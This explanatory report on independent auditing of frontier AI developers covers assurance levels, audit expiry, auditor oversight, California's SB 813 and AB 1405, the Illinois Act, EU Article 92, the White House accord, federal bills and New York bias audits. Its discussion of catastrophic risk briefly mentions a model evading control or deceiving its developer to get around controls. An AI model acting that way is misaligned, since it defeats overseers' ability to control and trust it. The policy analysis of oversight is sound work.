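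An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. Auditors have white-box access to every model, can question anyone relevant, and watch major decisions as the company makes them. They monitor its systems continuously and check its computing records for large training runs that it hasn't disclosed. This should catch most concealment. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor on the team is honest and competent. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. AAL-3 will therefore not be possible until such a body exists, even if the technology is ready.

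AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded and determined attempt to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and verify the company's computer chips, destroying a few to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting computing power the company had not declared. Brundage and colleagues have arms-control treaties in mind, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography could defeat the auditors.

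Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They add that higher levels suit cases where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. Companies racing to release the most capable model surely have such incentives, so AAL-2 is better understood as what was achievable in 2026 than as what the risks require.

The scale also combines several things into one number. The Hugging Face investigation was deep but narrow, and another audit could be broad but shallow. An AAL describes what the auditor could have found, so readers still need to know what the auditor examined and how well.

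### Why findings expire

An audit finding becomes less reliable as the system people are using diverges from the one the auditor tested. Suppose a company updates its product every week, and each update has a 3% chance of materially changing the risk. The chance that at least one update has done so is 11% after four weeks and about 55% after six months, by which time the audit is probably out of date.

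Brundage and colleagues want conditions attached to every conclusion. These would include the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an approved organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

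A company's safety culture and division of responsibilities change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters, tools and routing between models can change at any time, and only automated monitoring can keep up with them.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every small edit cancels a certificate, companies will spend their time renewing certificates and customers will start to ignore them. If only a new model cancels a certificate, a company could remove an important safeguard and stay certified. Brundage and colleagues say that the field has no agreed threshold. Another weakness at the lower assurance levels is that the auditor usually has to rely on the company to report its own changes.

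### The PCAOB model

Readers of an audit report rarely see the evidence behind it, so they can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks on their behalf. Congress created it after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere, in which auditors had approved misleading accounts. The board sets standards for auditing listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can punish those who break the rules.

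Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit, which could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but a government would give final approval to its standards. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI industry and the auditing firms, to prevent either from taking control. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, which would make it harder for any one government to dominate.

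One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and would reveal more than a review of the paperwork. But it would be expensive, and the inspectors would need to be as expert as the auditors, when developers are also competing to hire people with that expertise.

A PCAOB for AI would also have fewer standards to enforce at first. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, whereas Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. An inspector could check whether an auditor had read the records it cited, but would have less basis for disputing the auditor's judgement about a safeguard. Standards that take years to revise could fall behind the technology, and companies could learn to satisfy a fixed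 list of checks without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change.

Passing a law to create such a body may take years. In the meantime, they suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public reports on the quality of audits. One useful measure of quality would be how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

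### Accreditation and existing standards

Accreditation is meant to keep incompetent auditors from getting work, whereas inspection finds bad work after it is done. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with specialist certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation would earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality controls. Unaccredited people could still do limited technical tasks, and academic researchers could train as part-time auditors. Specialists are already scarce, and without these exceptions a strict entry requirement could leave too few to do the audits.

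Two existing standards partly cover this subject. One is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. The standard helps to ensure that the certifier is competent. But the certificate concerns the company's procedures, and a well-run company can still build a model with dangerous abilities.

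The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to individual evaluations. Evaluators must disclose who did the evaluation, what it included, how access was limited and whether the developer could restrict publication. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and may not accept payment that depends on the result. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much to rely on a report. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and because of the gaps that Bak-Coleman criticised, an evaluator could meet it and still have a reason to please the developer.

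### SB 813 and the designation of auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

The original bill would have given auditors far more power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are often on opposite sides, both opposed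 the bill. The bill's author later dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to write safety standards. The commission was removed from the bill in August 2026, two weeks before the governor signed it.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the application process. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency has to consider at least four things:

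- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
- whether it has enough people with technical expertise
- how it handles conflicts of interest
- whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses

An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it is assessing, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious kind of bribe. But the company can still hire a different IVO the next year, and companies' ability to switch auditors was the main problem in Gujarat.

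The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. They must cover failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's honesty or competence. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so it is unclear how the agency would learn about most of these problems.

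An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance or funding. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. It doesn't have to report what its audits found. An earlier version of the bill would have required IVOs to report on whether existing safety measures were adequate, which would have been much more useful to legislators.

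The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California, whereas Illinois now requires audits of large frontier developers. Companies' incentive to take part comes mostly from how courts would treat an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified through the SB 813 process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore present the audit as evidence of care, but the court could still find the developer negligent.

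This is a reasonable compromise between the original presumption and giving audits no legal weight, but the wording mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the system did well. It also sets no expiry date, so a court would have to decide how relevant a two-year-old audit is to a model that the company has updated many times since.

BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, raised a different problem in a letter opposing the bill. The state will convene working groups to help identify standards, but the law doesn't specify who makes the final decision or how a court should tell whether a standard applies. BSA also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sues them. It wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself prove negligence, but the final text states only that failing to follow a standard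 doesn't by itself create liability. Some companies seem likely to buy audits as a legal defense, and that may be the most realistic source of demand for a voluntary scheme.

### AB 1405 and the registry

The second law, AB 1405, covers a much larger group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include a check on whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but not a test of whether its model can help design a virus, unless the test formed part of such a check.

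To register, auditors describe their services, list any certifications they hold and the California laws they audit against, and explain their procedure, including the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information and gives each auditor a number to display in advertisements. AB 1405 requires no exam or minimum experience. The website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number in an advertisement may assume the agency has endorsed the auditor.

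The law's requirements for audit reports are stronger. A report must give the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest remedies for faults where appropriate. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would make some abstraction errors easier to spot. However, auditors only have to give the report to the company that hired them, so the people most likely to be misled may never see it. AB 1405 also gives auditors no right of access. If a company withholds records, auditors must disclose this, but they can't make the company hand the records over.

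Several rules are meant to keep auditors independent. Auditors can't check their own work, so a firm that designed a company's safety controls can't later audit them. People who held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months can't work on its audit, and nobody can seek or accept a job there while working on the audit. A 2025 version of the bill would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. Without that rule, auditors who hope to work for the company can join it as soon as the audit ends.

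Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules on reports and independence instead. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This avoids duplication, but two auditors doing the same work may answer to different authorities.

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms must not punish employees who do. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for ten years, so investigators can examine them.

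The PCAOB inspects audits without waiting for a complaint, whereas AB 1405 gives the agency express power to investigate only when someone reports a violation. But a company that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the public won't have read the audit report. Employees of the audit firm are therefore the most likely source of information, so protecting them is one of the most important parts of the law.

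The registry could also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

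### The argument that standards should come first

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because the state would be imposing audits before there were agreed standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight. They said the results would be expensive and inconsistent, and that bad audits could damage trust in both AI and auditing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the same groups call the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct.

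Part of this objection is mistaken, because AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to have an audit. It regulates the auditors when an audit is done for other reasons. The rest is harder to dismiss, because auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, each auditor can largely follow its own procedure. The California Board of Accountancy also predicted inconsistent audits. BSA made a similar point about SB 813, which doesn't require an IVO to have done comparable work before, hold a recognised accreditation or have its methods independently validated.

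Supporters replied that the field would not mature without some structure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the view of TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, that a registration scheme would help auditors develop common practices and a profession of their own. An Assembly analysis from April 2025, which CalMatters reproduces, said that companies' tests of their own systems are just as unregulated. It also said that audit firms such as Holistic AI and Babl had already appeared in response to New York City's law on hiring tools, and that auditors could borrow methods from other safety-critical industries. Anthropic supported the bill as a way to build a supply of qualified auditors.

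New York's experience suggests that demand brings in auditors, but checking a hiring tool for bias is very different from auditing a frontier developer. A better reply is that the bill was meant to provide much of what the business groups were asking for. If the problem is that nobody holds auditors accountable, rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and misconduct are a sensible place to start, and most of them don't depend on agreed technical standards. But registration can't show that an auditor is competent. The legislature postponed the registry from 2027 to 2029, which gives standards bodies two more years to write standards that registered auditors can follow.

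Other states are taking different approaches. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of licensing, which is closer to the order that California's critics wanted. TechNet, a technology trade group, said that Ohio has considered an IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme, in an objection included in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It warned that companies could face several incompatible definitions of good practice. SB 813 reduces this risk somewhat by directing California's agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept work that companies have already commissioned to meet similar requirements. For that to work, the agency will need a way to compare audits from different states, including their depth and whether their findings still apply.

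## Laws that require audits or guarantee access

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire third-party auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois that does. California's new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The European Union relies on a regulator, which can demand access to a model and test it under Article 92 of the AI Act. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and Congress has several bills but hasn't passed any of them. The July text of one bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), had detailed rules on auditors.

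| | Illinois Act | EU, Article 92 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Voluntary promise | Bill, since revised |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Providers of general-purpose models | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Frontier developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with stricter rules for the largest |
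| Who evaluates | An auditor the developer hires | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | An auditor the company hires | An auditor the developer hires, plus a licensed IVO for the largest |
| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Whatever the Commission specifies, up to employee level | Not in the December timetable | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish | Not in the December timetable | A summary and a redacted report |
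| Refusal | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for having no proper audit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Act (Public Act 104-0538) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it controls models that only its own staff use.

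Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far it involved outside evaluators. Every three months, it normally has to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use.

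An outside auditor must check each year whether the developer has met these duties. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't license auditors, create a body to inspect their work, or limit how long they can keep a client. A developer can also replace an auditor it finds too strict, as was possible under the old system in Gujarat.

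The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Hugging Face investigation showed that working on site needn't weaken an audit. A ban on notes is a bigger problem because it would leave a second auditor very little to check.

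The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must assess the developer's internal controls, describe the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them.

The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive only the redacted copy, and even on request are entitled only to a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" these two bodies from freedom of information requests, which suggests legislators expected the state to obtain one occasionally. But the Act doesn't give the state a right to unredacted reports. An official who suspects a redaction hides a serious finding would probably have to go to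 court.

The Attorney General can sue a developer that has no audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act doesn't list refusing access as a separate violation. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires, but a court would have to agree. The fines are also small. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the first fine, so complying in the first year would save a company little or no money, and bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

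### What an Illinois audit would miss

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but does not judge whether the framework is adequate. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to test whether each model can help people make biological weapons, bring in two outside laboratories, and delay the release if novices do much better with the model than without it. A competitor's framework says only that the company tests its models regularly and that senior staff consider the results. The competitor would easily pass its audit, while the more careful developer would risk a fine for skipping a single test.

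The Act therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because anyone can compare them, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. But a framework can cover all ten subjects and still be weak on each.

The right of access to "materials" clearly covers documents, but it may not cover interviewing staff or testing the model. The FRONTIER Act's nearly identical passage on compliance audits adds records, personnel and systems to the list. Without those additions, an auditor in Illinois could read that a company's filter blocks dangerous requests but have no clear right to test it. Such an audit might not even reach AAL-1, which includes testing the model and interviewing key employees.

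A yearly audit is also slow for an industry that changes its products so often. In the earlier example of a product with weekly updates, the chance that at least one update has materially changed the risk rises to about 79% after a year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public might not see the first reports until early 2029. It doesn't require an extra audit after a major release or a serious incident.

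Many harms fall outside the audit. A chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves, or a model that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, would not normally meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not count as a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Because the framework has to cover internal use, an auditor could still have asked whether OpenAI followed its own rules for monitoring agents. That could have been very useful if the rules were specific.

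NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. This is largely true, but it matters much less for a compliance audit than it would if Illinois asked auditors to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if experts disagree about which tests are best. NetChoice also complained that nobody could measure "unreasonable catastrophic risk", a phrase that is not in the enacted text.

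### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, passed in 2025 and inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the act requires developers of the largest models to have safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers. The act doesn't require an independent audit, which Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists as a gap in accountability.

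SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger federal rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep them. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. These can expose a scandal, but they are unlikely to catch a company that quietly skips a test.

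*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a more sympathetic account of SB 53. It describes the problem that the law is meant to solve. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be seriously harmed in the meantime. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The disclosures are supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

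This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but only if someone verifies the disclosures. Otherwise, legislators will be learning about AI risk from the companies they may want to regulate. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The state's new process for designating IVOs may increase the supply of competent auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois has added an audit requirement, but the audits only check compliance.

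The Carnegie project also shows how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### The European Union's power to evaluate models

According to *LawAI Research Notes II*, the AI Act doesn't impose a general duty of external audit on developers of general-purpose models, although some high-risk AI systems need periodic checks by an outside body. Article 92 instead lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so for either of two reasons:

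- It wants to know whether a company is complying with the AI Act, and the information it has already requested isn't enough.
- It wants to investigate risks to the EU as a whole from one of the most powerful models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

The AI Office may discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company before demanding access. A formal demand must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

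Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission may request the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the company's employees have. This would allow all the white-box methods Casper and colleagues describe, and it is far stronger than the Illinois right to "materials".

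Two less prominent provisions address practical problems that can ruin an evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for evaluators' access. If a test needed 100,000 queries and the developer allowed ten a minute, the test would take about a week of continuous running. The Commission can also order the developer to turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This would help keep test questions secret, although the evaluators would still have to trust or verify that the logging was off.

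The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can select them through an open call, keep a list of approved experts, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary procurement. The developer may object to an expert but can't veto one. After appointing an expert, the Commission may dismiss them in response to the developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the criteria. This is closer to the reformed system in Gujarat than anything in American law is, because an expert doesn't need to please the developer to get the next appointment.

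The independence rules may make it hard to find experienced people. When the Commission assesses an expert, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's and Apollo Research's agreements with OpenAI, for example, would count against them for at least a year. The Commission can still appoint experts who have such ties. It will probably have to choose between evaluators who know frontier models well because they work with the developers, and others who are more independent but less experienced.

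Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

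The AI Office decides whether to evaluate a model, so a developer might go years without an evaluation, whereas Illinois requires one audit a year. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings, and the implementing regulation protects business secrets, so the public may learn little from an evaluation that doesn't end in a fine. The access rules cover the model and the systems that run it, so the Commission has to use its separate power to request documents and information to find out how a company decided to release a model.

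The AI Office used that separate power first, when it sent requests for information in August. It doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet, so nobody knows how a developer will react to a demand for its weights. The law makes a slow start likely, since the office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has requested is insufficient.

### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

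Regular outside testing in the EU depends on the voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own evaluations. The developers choose these evaluators, who need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security.

The Code has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or safer. It may also go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

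The exceptions are understandable, since repeating a full evaluation for every minor update would achieve little and specialists are scarce. But a developer using the exception for similarly safe models has to make much the same judgement that an outside evaluator would otherwise check. The exception for failed searches could also apply often, because a developer that offered evaluators one week and poor terms might well find nobody. The main safeguard is that developers who use an exception must justify it in their report to the AI Office, which can ask for more information or evaluate the model itself. Those powers also cover Meta, which didn't sign the Code.

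### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 set out four undated safety commitments. The six companies that signed it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable from the White House statement. By the end of December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

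Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards an auditor might check them against. An auditor could use that month to comment on the draft standards, which might improve them. But it would then be judging its own work, the kind of conflict of interest Desai complained about.

The companies have promised only to hire an auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a frontier developer, so companies will probably turn to firms they already work with. OpenAI and Anthropic have already chosen outside assessors, so either might be able to keep its promise without hiring anyone new.

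The accord has some value because it covers Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, which have said less about outside assessment than Anthropic and OpenAI have. It also sets a public deadline, so journalists can ask each company in January whom it hired and what the auditor may see. However, Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, and companies can leave it without breaking any law.

Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in a letter that audits must be mandatory and independent. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The December timetable fits that description, because the task force and the companies agreed on it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

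### Federal drafts that would judge adequacy

The first detailed federal proposal in 2026 was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in the House in June. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one every six months. The IVO would check compliance and also judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, a judgment Illinois doesn't require of its auditors.

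The draft defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so a developer that predicted $20 billion in benefits could argue that its safeguards were adequate. Most people would probably not accept that risk, particularly if the benefits went mainly to the company and its customers. The IVO would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and neither estimate is likely to be reliable for a new model. NetChoice's complaint about missing standards is much stronger here than in Illinois.

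In other respects the draft is better designed than the Illinois Act. IVOs could examine records and systems and question staff, and would have to report any important limit on their access. They would send their reports directly to the government. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within seven days, which partly solves the problem of findings going out of date. The Center could also order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier result, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the draft doesn't require anyone to publish them. The audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

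ML Strategies, a consultancy, reported in August that the draft had stalled because of opposition to its proposed override of state laws. By then Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the date of introduction as 23 July.

The July text would divide developers by size. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally. This division makes sense when qualified evaluators are scarce, because it reserves the most demanding assessments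 for the few companies that probably pose the greatest risk.

The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Unlike in Illinois, federal or state officials who thought the developer had removed too much could ask the department to compare the redactions with the full text.

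Under the July text, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would give outside testing the kind of backing Bogen has called for.

The rules for IVOs themselves are more mixed. Developers would still choose and pay them. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations would assess a frontier model, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But in the formula for when honesty is in an auditor's interest, immunity removes much of the penalty for a careless or overly generous report. The main remaining penalty would be the loss of a licence, which the department would have to revoke if a model that the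 IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO would keep its licence if it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it, which gives auditors a reason to put faults in writing.

The requirement could also start late, because the largest developers would have a year from the date the department first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on the work. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the industry.

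### The bills of December 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The federal proposals differ most in how much control the government would take from the developer. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. A developer that refused access to evaluators would presumably struggle to get that approval, so it would have a stronger reason to cooperate than a fine would give it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members,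 would place government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a similar arrangement, but the draft's evaluators would work for the government, so a company couldn't remove them by cancelling a contract. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

None of the three is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unlike the draft that stalled in the summer, the December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

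The Illinois Act lets developers comply with federal rules on reporting and audits instead of the state's own, if they are at least substantially equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits, so the White House accord couldn't qualify in its present form. Unless Congress acts before 2028, Illinois will be the first place in the United States where frontier developers must give an auditor access.

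## What earlier audit laws achieved

Illinois's first compulsory audits of frontier AI developers are more than a year away, but two older laws already require companies to hire outside auditors to examine their algorithms every year. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Both laws have produced many audits, but there is little evidence that the audits made the algorithms fairer or safer.

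### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias each year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

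The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the number.

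Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, a cutoff that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

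Missing data can also hide a disparity. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selected 14 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women in that group, the true ratio is just under 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many audited tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold.

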